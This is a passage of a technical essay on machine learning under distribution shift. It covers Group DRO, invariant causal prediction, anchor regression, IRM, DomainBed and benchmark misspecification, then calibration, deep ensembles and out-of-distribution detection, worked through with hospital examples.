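These results are strong evidence that Group DRO can protect a model against a known shortcut, but much weaker evidence about unknown shifts. The researchers defined the groups in advance, used group labels to tune the models and tested them on the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues point out that many real shifts fit this pattern, including differences between laboratory batches and between groups of patients. Their additional experiments suggest that the groups need not match the shortcut perfectly.

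### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, but these labels are often missing. Kumar looked for the rare groups in Waterbirds by blurring each training image and checking whether an ordinary trained model's answer changed. Blurring should be more likely to change the answer for an exception the model has memorised than for an image it classifies by its background. The answer changed for about 70% of the images in the two rare groups but for at most 7.3% in either common group.

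Retraining with equal sampling of the groups found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. This is a large gain from a simple test, but Kumar ran it on only one dataset with one random seed. Blurring may not expose shortcuts that don't look like backgrounds.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had more trouble finding groups. They used a method that sorts images by which parts the model relies on, and it worked reliably only when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. In photos of faces, where gender was the shortcut for blond hair, the method often grouped the images by background colour instead. In another dataset, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

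### Eight training images and two validation images

Delzer and Bender also tested what happens when the groups are known but tiny. In eight of their nine tests, each rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation, the step in which a developer compares settings and chooses the final model. They first trained a model with ERM and then tried to correct it with Group DRO and other methods. This selection gives the accuracy on large test sets with the true group labels:

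| Dataset and shortcut | Average over groups, before | Average over groups, Group DRO | Worst group, before | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 1.8% | 50.3% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 56.3% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.0% | 38.2% | 39.4% |
| Tissue samples, hospital | 55.3% | 72.6% | 9.2% | 53.9% |

Group DRO raised average accuracy across groups in all nine tests, by 0.3 to 17.3 points. But worst-group accuracy stayed below 60% in seven of them, so most of the corrected models would still be unsafe for the rare group. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Group DRO because developers normally use it from the start of training. Here it was applied to trained ERM models, most of which already classified every training image correctly, leaving little loss to reduce.

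Choosing the settings was also a problem. Delzer and Bender compared validation and test scores for two other correction methods, which are meant to remove the shortcut from a network's internal calculations. The validation scores were consistently too high, and relying on them sometimes meant choosing a worse model. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the rare groups were larger, the model with the best validation score had a test accuracy of 76.6% averaged over groups. A version that differed in one setting reached 81.1%.

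This is hardly surprising with two validation images. A model that is right about only half the cases in a rare group has a 25% chance of getting both images right, so about five of 20 such models would appear perfect if their errors were independent. A model that is right about 90% of the group has a 19% chance of getting at least one image wrong, and the developer might then discard it. Group DRO has the same problem, since Delzer and Bender used the same two images per group to choose when to stop its training.

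By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a fixed model's accuracy on a group to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes 185 independent cases from that group. A hospital may be able to collect that many from a rare group of patients it already treats, but it cannot collect any from patients with a disease that has not yet appeared. It therefore cannot include those patients as a group in training or check whether the robust model works for them.

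## Can a model rely on relationships that stay the same?

A hospital may have records from several places and years, though none of patients with a disease that has not yet appeared. Some relationships in those records will be the same in every place and year, and others will differ. A relationship that has held through several changes seems more likely to hold through the next one, so a developer could train a model to use only the relationships that stayed the same.

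Random shuffling hides these differences. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Different people wrote the digits under different conditions, but the dataset's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Random folds in cross-validation have the same effect. Methods that look for stable relationships keep the data grouped by environment, such as hospital, year or type of scanner.

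### Two hospitals and a drug

Suppose researchers want to estimate how ill past patients were, but some old records list only each patient's exposure to a toxin, $x_1$, and the dose of a drug, $x_2$. Exposure causes the illness, and doctors then choose the dose according to its severity, $y$:

$$y = x_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = y + s + \eta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are random variation with variance 1, and $s$ is the hospital's dosing policy. Doctors at hospital A give one unit more than the severity suggests ($s=1$), and doctors at hospital B give one unit less ($s=-1$). Exposure has an average of 0 at both hospitals, with variance 1 at A and 4 at B. The table gives the best linear rule at each hospital and its mean squared error:

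| Features used | Best rule at A | Error at A | Best rule at B | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Exposure | $x_1$ | 1 | $x_1$ | 1 |
| Dose | $0.67x_2 - 0.67$ | 0.67 | $0.83x_2 + 0.83$ | 0.83 |
| Both | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5$ | 0.5 | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5$ | 0.5 |

Only the rule based on exposure alone is the same at both hospitals and has the same error. The rules that use the dose are more accurate, but they depend on the local dosing policy.

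### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical procedure:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether one rule fits all the environments with the same distribution of errors. For example, fit the rule on all hospitals but one and check its predictions at the hospital left out.
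3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Keep only the features that appear in every remaining set.

In the example, only the set containing exposure passes, so the procedure returns exposure. The developer does not have to know what differed between the hospitals. The main assumption is that the differences did not affect how the label depends on its direct causes. If that holds, the rule that predicts the label from all its direct causes is the same everywhere, and so are its errors.

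Peters and colleagues prove that if the test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning any feature that is not a direct cause. If the test does not reject the true set of direct causes, that set is among those remaining, so any feature that appears in every remaining set must be a direct cause.

This guarantee makes the procedure cautious. With data from only one hospital, the empty set passes and the procedure returns nothing. It may also leave out real causes, and Arjovsky and colleagues found in simulations that it rejected most of them. There can also be too many sets to test, since 30 features give more than a billion. Images are a further problem because their individual features are pixels, which don't cause tumours.

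A developer who splits the records by something the illness affects, such as the dose, can make a stable relationship look unstable. Splitting them by year of birth avoids this problem, since the illness cannot affect when a patient was born.

### When is the causal rule the best choice?

ERM on the pooled records of both hospitals gives the rule $\tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac13 x_2$, with an error of 0.67. The causal rule, $x_1$, has an error of 1, so relying on the stable relationship raises the source error by half. At a new hospital with dosing policy $s$, the pooled rule's error is

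$$\frac{5 + s^2}{9}$$

The two rules are equally good when doctors add 2 units to every dose. When they add 10, the pooled rule's error is 11.7, while the causal rule's is still 1.

If the dosing policy can change without limit, so can the error of any rule that gives the dose any weight. Similarly, if exposures can become arbitrarily large, any rule that gives exposure a weight other than 1 can have an arbitrarily large error. The causal rule is therefore the only linear rule with a limit on its worst-case error. Arjovsky and colleagues state a general version of this result. If the inputs may change in any way but the average label for given direct causes stays the same, the best worst-case predictor uses the direct causes and nothing else. (They also allow the amount of randomness in the label to vary within a limit.)

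The conclusion can reverse if the mechanism that produces the label changes. Suppose a more dangerous form of the toxin appears at hospital B, where each unit of exposure now adds two units of severity instead of one. The causal rule's error rises from 1 to 5, but the pooled rule's error rises only to 2.4, because doctors still adjust the dose to how ill the patient is. An unstable feature can thus protect a model against a change in a relationship that the developer believed was stable.

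Restricting a model to causes is a serious limitation in medicine because symptoms are effects of disease. Such a model would have to diagnose influenza without considering fever. Label shift causes a similar problem. A method that requires the same symptoms to give the same probability of illness at every training hospital would exclude fever as a predictor if the hospitals had different rates of influenza.

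### Anchor regression

A hospital may expect dosing policies to change, but not without limit. Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler proposed in 2018 together with the three inventors of invariant causal prediction, is a compromise for this case. Let $r = y - f(x)$ be the error of a prediction and $\bar r_e$ its average in environment $e$. The method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_e)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_e^{\,2}\big]$$

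With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is the same as ERM. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to errors that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. In the example, the best weight on the dose is $1/(2+\gamma)$, so it falls from 1/3 towards 0 as $\gamma$ grows.

For linear models, Rothenhäusler and his colleagues proved that the result has the lowest worst-case error over shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those between the training environments. The dosing policies differ from their average by 1 unit, so $\gamma = 4$ protects against changes of up to 2 units:

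| Rule | Weight on dose | Error, policy of 1 unit | Error, 2 units | Error, 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 4$ | 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| Causal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression is a form of DRO in which the differences between environments determine which changes the ambiguity set contains, and $\gamma$ determines how large they can be. As with other ambiguity sets, the developer cannot determine from the source data how large to make the set. The method also protects only against kinds of change that have already occurred. If both hospitals had the same dosing policy, anchor regression would return the ERM rule however large $\gamma$ was.

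### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could find stable relationships in images, where the useful features are not listed in advance. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), divides the model into a representation $\Phi$, which calculates features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which makes a prediction from those features. It looks for features for which one classifier is the best in every environment:

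$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$. This is hard to compute, since checking the condition means finding the best classifier in every environment for each candidate representation. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

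Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the risk in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, which adds to the penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

To test the method, the researchers built Colored MNIST, which turns the example with a stable feature and a shortcut into pictures:

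1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time.
3. Colour each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
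|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy fell by almost 17 points in the training environments but rose by 50 in the test environment, to within about 6 points of a model given no colour information. Worst-case training over the two training environments would not have had this effect, because relying on colour gives at least 80% accuracy in both. IRM can use the difference between 80% accuracy in one environment and 90% in the other as a sign that colour is unreliable.

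### Too few environments

The penalty does not always detect a shortcut. In the two-hospital example, the ERM rule overestimates severity by a third of a unit on average at A and underestimates it by the same amount at B. But multiplying its predictions by any number would not reduce its error at either hospital, so the penalty is zero. Among linear rules, the practical version of IRM therefore returns the ERM rule for every value of $\lambda$. The original version would reject it if the classifier can add a constant to the predictions.

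Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a problem that affects the original version of IRM too. Suppose two shortcuts each vary randomly with variance 1. At hospital A, the first averages +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the second averages +0.5 and −0.5. At hospital B, these averages are swapped. Each shortcut is unstable on its own, but their sum averages +1.5 for the sick and −1.5 for the healthy at both hospitals and gives the right label 86% of the time. IRM therefore accepts the sum as a stable feature. If both relationships reverse at a new hospital, the sum is right only 14% of the time.

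A third hospital where both shortcuts average +1 and −1 would show that the sum is unstable. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the observed inputs are a linear mixture of stable features and shortcuts. If there are more environments than shortcut features, IRM finds the best stable predictor, apart from unusual coincidences. Otherwise, a predictor that uses shortcuts can satisfy IRM's condition with a lower risk, so IRM selects it. Enough environments may be unavailable in practice, since a photograph may have thousands of background features and few datasets come from thousands of hospitals.

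A nonlinear predictor can rely on stable features near the training data and behave like ERM everywhere else. With 100 shortcut features, it can differ from the best stable predictor on fewer than 4 in a million training cases, so its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it matches ERM on nearly all cases, and if the shortcuts reverse strongly enough, almost all its answers are wrong.

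This proves that a model can have a nearly perfect IRM score and still fail after a shift, but not that training would produce such a model. Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments sufficient in their experiments. However, a developer who sees a low penalty cannot tell whether the trained model is one that will fail. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments cover nearly every possible future, ERM or DRO should do just as well.

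### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms for predicting in unseen environments, a problem known as domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared it, Group DRO and six other algorithms with ERM under the same conditions in their 2020 paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

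Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Rotated MNIST shows digits at different angles, and Colored MNIST is also included. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in different styles, such as photographs and drawings. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita contains photographs of animals taken by cameras in different places. In every test, the researchers hid one environment and trained on the others. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

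Somebody has to choose among the 20 combinations, and the target data are supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Choose the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the training environments, as in ordinary validation.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the environment left out, and retrain on all of them.
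- Choose the model that is most accurate on held-out target data. They call this rule an oracle, because a developer facing an unknown shift could not use it.

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best other algorithm, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
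| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average under any rule. With ordinary validation, ERM also beat the best earlier results the researchers listed for four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images), but caution that other algorithms might also gain from these techniques. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed as evidence that inconsistent testing, more than better algorithms, had produced most of the earlier gains.

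On Colored MNIST, IRM, which is designed to ignore shortcuts, was almost 12 points better than ERM when the researchers chose its settings with target data, but no better when they used ordinary validation. These results are averages over three tests, each with a different environment hidden, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% in the original experiment. When the reversed environment is hidden, colour predicts the label correctly in about 85% of the validation cases and shape in only 75%, so validation favours models that rely on colour. Leaving out one training environment at a time does not help, because colour also predicts the label in the environment left out.

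### Could these benchmarks have shown a benefit?

A benchmark can reveal the advantage of ignoring a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the benchmark's target data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays of sick patients showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. The model would still look robust at a second hospital that also took its X-rays after treatment. The problem would appear only when someone used the model on undiagnosed patients, who don't have the tube yet.

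Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the target. In an earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. state that a test is reliable only if the shortcut's relationship to the label reverses in the target or becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

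In the two-feature example, source and target accuracy rise together on a misspecified test, where the shortcut is right in 90% of target cases, but not on a well-specified one, where it is right in only 5%. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, so a benchmark on which source accuracy closely predicts target accuracy cannot be a good test of resistance to shortcuts.

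When they checked the leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and a similar collection called WILDS, most still showed this close relationship, and only a few were well specified. Colored MNIST with the reversed environment hidden meets the condition by design. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noted that in their other six datasets, the environment changes the images but probably provides little information about how images relate to labels. *OoD Bench* (2022) had grouped benchmarks by their dominant kind of shift and found that algorithms that did well on one kind had limitations on the other.

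A dataset that shows a close relationship overall can still contain images that are useful as a test. Salaudeen and colleagues used OODSelect to find subsets of such images in datasets of this kind. The absence of a relationship is not enough to show that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since mislabelled training data can also break the relationship.

Given this criticism, DomainBed's averages are good evidence that ERM is hard to beat when the style of the images changes, but weak evidence about a shortcut that reverses. The criticism does much less to show that the specialised methods work. On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, IRM was about 1.8 points less accurate than ERM even with oracle selection, so its protection lowers accuracy when no shortcut fails. On Colored MNIST, where IRM could help, its settings had to be chosen using target data. The theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues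 do not depend on any benchmark.

Better selection rules might help. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, train a model with two sets of features, one meant to be stable and one specific to each environment, and require the two sets to be independent among cases with the same label. They report average accuracy similar to that of other methods and higher accuracy in the worst environment. Choosing settings by how well the features met this requirement also worked better than standard validation and needs no target data. But the inventors ran these tests themselves, and the method still assumes that the mechanism that determines the label never changes.

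Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for well-specified tests in natural events such as a pandemic, which can break relationships that had held for years. A hospital could test its candidate models on records from the last pandemic to find out which ones had relied on those relationships. But the next pandemic may break different relationships or change how the illness develops.

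## Can a model signal when its predictions should not be relied on?

Even if nobody can predict how a model will perform in the next epidemic, a hospital might still use it safely if it could flag the patients it was likely to misdiagnose, so that a doctor could diagnose them instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh compare this to what engineers call safe fail. Safe-fail devices, such as fuses and boiler safety valves, protect people when something goes wrong, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

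### The reject option

The simplest way for a model to signal an unreliable prediction is the reject option. If the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer, is below a threshold, it gives no answer and a person decides. The threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. If a wrong diagnosis costs ten times as much as a doctor's review, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

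The earlier example with a stable feature and a shortcut shows how much this can help. The model is 99% confident when the two features agree and 77% confident when they disagree, so it refers the cases where they disagree. After the shortcut reverses, these make up 81.5% of all cases. By referring them, the model misdiagnoses 14% of all patients, compared with 95% if it had to answer every time. However, it is still 99% confident in the cases it does answer, and most of those answers are wrong.

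The reject option is only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates. Classification models are usually least confident near the decision boundary, where the predicted answer changes. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider this reasonable where training cases are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the overlap between classes. In regions with no training cases, the boundary's position depends only on the model's inductive bias, so distance from it gives little indication of whether a prediction is correct.

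For instance, suppose every training patient had a blood value $x$ between 3 and 7, and the model's log-odds of illness are $x-5$. A patient with a value of 7 gets an 88% probability of illness. A patient with a value of 15 gets a more extreme probability, 99.995%, even though there are no training data near that value to support it.

Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of features, however confident the model is. This is possible in a hospital, but not when a machine has to act within milliseconds. Such a machine needs a safe way to stop, like the dead man's switch on a train.

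### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting values. Its prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere their answers depend partly on chance, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

For a yes-or-no question, let $p_m$ be the probability of illness from network $m$, and $\bar p$ the average over all $M$ networks. The variance of the predicted outcome then has two parts:

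$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m} p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses the law of total variance to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If four networks all give a probability of 50% for one patient's outcome, the whole variance of 0.25 is aleatoric. If two give 95% and two give 5% for a second patient, the average is again 50%, but 0.20 of the 0.25 comes from disagreement between the networks. The second patient's outcome may therefore be predictable if somebody can find out which networks are right.

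Underspecification can be useful in an ensemble, because disagreement between the models can signal that a prediction is unreliable. For example, if the 50 ImageNet models that D'Amour and colleagues trained were combined into an ensemble, differences between their predictions on damaged photographs could serve as a warning.

However, networks can make the same mistake. When the shortcut is the better predictor in the source, every network that minimises source risk relies on it, so their predictions agree before and after the reversal. Haußmann and colleagues list four origins of epistemic uncertainty: chance in training, too few data, a model class that cannot express the truth, and a shift in the data. Changing the random seed mainly reveals the first. Haußmann and colleagues also point out that most uncertainty measures are calibrated only for i.i.d. data, so whether a measure rises after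 a shift depends on the method.

### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

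Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. If a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and makes 400 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

A model with a low ECE may still not be useful. If 10% of patients are ill, a model that gives everyone a 10% probability of illness is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help a hospital choose whom to refer. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened.

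The most common repair is temperature scaling. The developer divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, chosen to fit held-out source data best. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. Scaling doesn't change the model's answers or, with two classes, the order of its predictions from most to least confident. A hospital that always refers the 10% of patients whose predictions are least confident would therefore refer the same patients after scaling.

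### The 2019 test of calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They tested image models on pictures with 16 kinds of artificial damage, each at five levels of intensity. They also used news texts, genetic data and a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, in which they replaced some of the category labels in the inputs with random ones.

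Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Methods that were well calibrated on source data were usually not well calibrated on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on source data and under small shifts, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply under larger ones. On the advertisements, its Brier score after the shift was worse than with no correction.

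Deep ensembles did best on most measures. Doubling the width of a single network brought no such improvement under medium or large shifts, so extra parameters alone do not explain the ensembles' advantage. Five networks were enough for most of the gain, although adding more, up to 50, still helped slightly. Methods that modelled uncertainty only in the last layer of a network did worse than an ordinary network on shifted images.

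One result suggests that source data are a poor guide to choosing a method. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the network's weights had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set, but it gave the best probabilities once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. This method was hard to get working on larger datasets. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the digit models on images without digits, most methods still gave confident answers.

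### Has calibration under shift improved since?

Artificially damaged images may not resemble those affected by the changes that occur in hospitals. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including new mammography scanners, tissue-staining methods and wildlife camera locations. They fixed the training methods' settings in advance, using only source data, because a developer has no shifted test set to tune them on.

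Ensembles again improved calibration, both on source data and after a shift. Models that started from a broadly trained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and an ensemble of such models gave the best results overall. Correcting each network's confidence before averaging also worked better than correcting the average.

For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the data used to correct its confidence. Newer methods designed for shifts were not necessarily better than simple ones. Methods that improved calibration after a shift often worsened it on the source data, so a developer who judges methods by source calibration may reject the ones that would help when the data change.

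Severe shifts remain a problem for newer image models. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrections fitted to source data helped under mild damage, but at the two highest levels, temperature scaling made the ECE 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected models.

The least encouraging results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features. They kept the encoders fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, as users of such models often do, then added simulated clouds and other disturbances to the test images. On two of the datasets, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.3 points on clean images, and encoders trained on ordinary photographs had 2.4. At the third level of cloud, the encoders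 trained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident, with an average ECE of 44 points compared with 25 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could make up for this. A Gaussian process roughly halved the expected calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. With the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a reject option based on confidence still accepted nearly all the answers.

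Ensembles probably did poorly in the satellite study because all the classifiers used the same fixed encoder, so the result may not contradict Roschewitz and colleagues. If cloud makes the encoder produce misleading features, every classifier receives them, and their predictions are unlikely to differ much. The last-layer methods that did badly in 2019 had the same limitation. A hospital that builds an ensemble by retraining only the last layer of a bought model would probably get less protection than one that trains separate networks.

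*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a new method that had a lower ECE than most competitors at every level of image damage. The paper also tests the method on a language model trained on easy science questions and then given questions from other collections. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and a method with a lower ECE than others can still leave a model seriously overconfident.

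### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Following Varshney and Alemzadeh's advice to refer rare cases requires a way to recognise them, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how familiar each input is and rejects those that score below a threshold. Some detectors use the model's confidence as the score. Others measure how close the input is to training cases in the network's internal features.

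Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how a shortcut can mislead both kinds. If a model learned to distinguish dogs, foxes and wolves from images in which most of the dogs were on grass, it may classify a cat on grass as a dog with high confidence. Their method groups the training images of each class by which class the model confuses them with, then measures the distance from a new image to the centre of each group. In their tests on datasets with strong shortcuts, its average AUC was 4.7% higher than that of the next best method.

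Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more basic, because neither confidence nor distance measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A model can have low confidence on a familiar image because it is ambiguous, and high confidence on an unfamiliar one because it strongly resembles one class. Distance can mislead too, since a familiar case can be unusual and an unfamiliar one can have ordinary features. They find that larger models, more data, estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs don't fix this.

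When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a good detector's alarms are false, as with a test for a rare disease. If a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar patients and 5% of familiar ones, and one patient in 100 is unfamiliar, only 16% of the patients it flags are unfamiliar. A hospital may accept this, since a false alarm only leads to a review. But staff who find nothing unusual in five out of six flagged cases may stop paying attention.

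### When can detection be learned?

A detector must learn to recognise unfamiliar kinds of input from training data that contain only familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when any algorithm can do this. They call detection learnable for a set of possible situations if there is an algorithm whose risk approaches the lowest achievable risk in each situation as the training data grow. They proved that no such algorithm exists in several broad settings and found conditions under which one does.

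The first obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the extreme case, familiar and unfamiliar patients have identical records. The best rule then accepts everyone if 10% of future patients are unfamiliar and rejects everyone if 90% are, and it is wrong about 10% of patients either way. The training data contain no unfamiliar patients, so they are the same in both cases. A rule that rejects a share $r$ of patients has an error of $0.1+0.8r$ in the first case and $0.9-0.8r$ in the second. These errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

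Detection can also be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar patients never share an input. Suppose a laboratory test has two million possible readings. In one case, familiar patients can have any of them. In the other, a random half of the readings belong to familiar patients and the rest to unfamiliar ones. A thousand training patients will nearly all have different readings in either case, so we cannot tell from their data which case is true. A detector that accepts new readings will miss the unfamiliar patients in the second case, and one that rejects them will constantly raise false alarms in the first. More data would help, but the problem would return with a test that has more possible readings.

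In the journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that this second setting is learnable for detectors based on ordinary neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for less pessimistic answers by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed may depend on the unknown distribution. Separate supports are still not enough under this definition, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes possible if the two supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart, or if they are separate and one of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

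In the first case, the detector accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training case and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none lies that close to a familiar one. It becomes less likely to reject a familiar input as training cases fill the familiar region. With one measurement that ranges over 10 units and $\tau = 1$, five evenly spaced cases cover the range. With 20 such measurements, covering every combination takes more than $10^{21}$ cases. Real records occupy only a small part of this space, so practical detectors may need far fewer cases, though the number depends on the data.

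These theorems do not rule out detectors that work well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images often come from clearly different collections. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such favourable properties may explain why detectors succeed in practice. A hospital relying on such a detector would have to assume that patients with a new disease also differ clearly from its previous patients.

### Familiar records with new answers

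Detection does not help against a pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the inputs do not, because a detector's score depends only on the input. If it flagged 5% of patients before the change, it still flags 5% afterwards, even if reversed labels have raised the model's error from 5% to 95%. The model's confidence and the disagreement within an ensemble stay the same for the same reason. Fang and colleagues define an unfamiliar case as one whose true label was not among the training labels, so their framework does not cover a familiar label that now goes with different records.

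A reversed shortcut can be easier to detect, because it can change how often familiar records occur. In the two-feature example, every combination of the two features appears in the source, so a detector that examines one patient at a time finds nothing unusual. But the features now disagree in most patients instead of a minority. Anyone who compared a batch of new records with the old ones would notice this change, but they would still need outcomes to find out which feature had become unreliable.

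### Credal sets

A probability of 50% can describe a coin that we know is fair or a patient about whom we know nothing. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can distinguish the two cases. The coin's set contains only the probability 50%, while the patient's might contain every probability from 0% to 100%. The width of the range represents epistemic uncertainty, and each distribution in the set still represents the randomness of the outcome.

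One way to build such a set is to keep the predictions of several models instead of averaging them. In *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026) describe credal Bayesian deep learning, which returns a set of predictions from Bayesian networks. Another way is to widen a single prediction into a range that allows for change. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% probability of illness, and we trust that at least 70% of future patients with this record will be like those in the source. If the rest could all be healthy or all ill, the probability lies between 7% and 37%.

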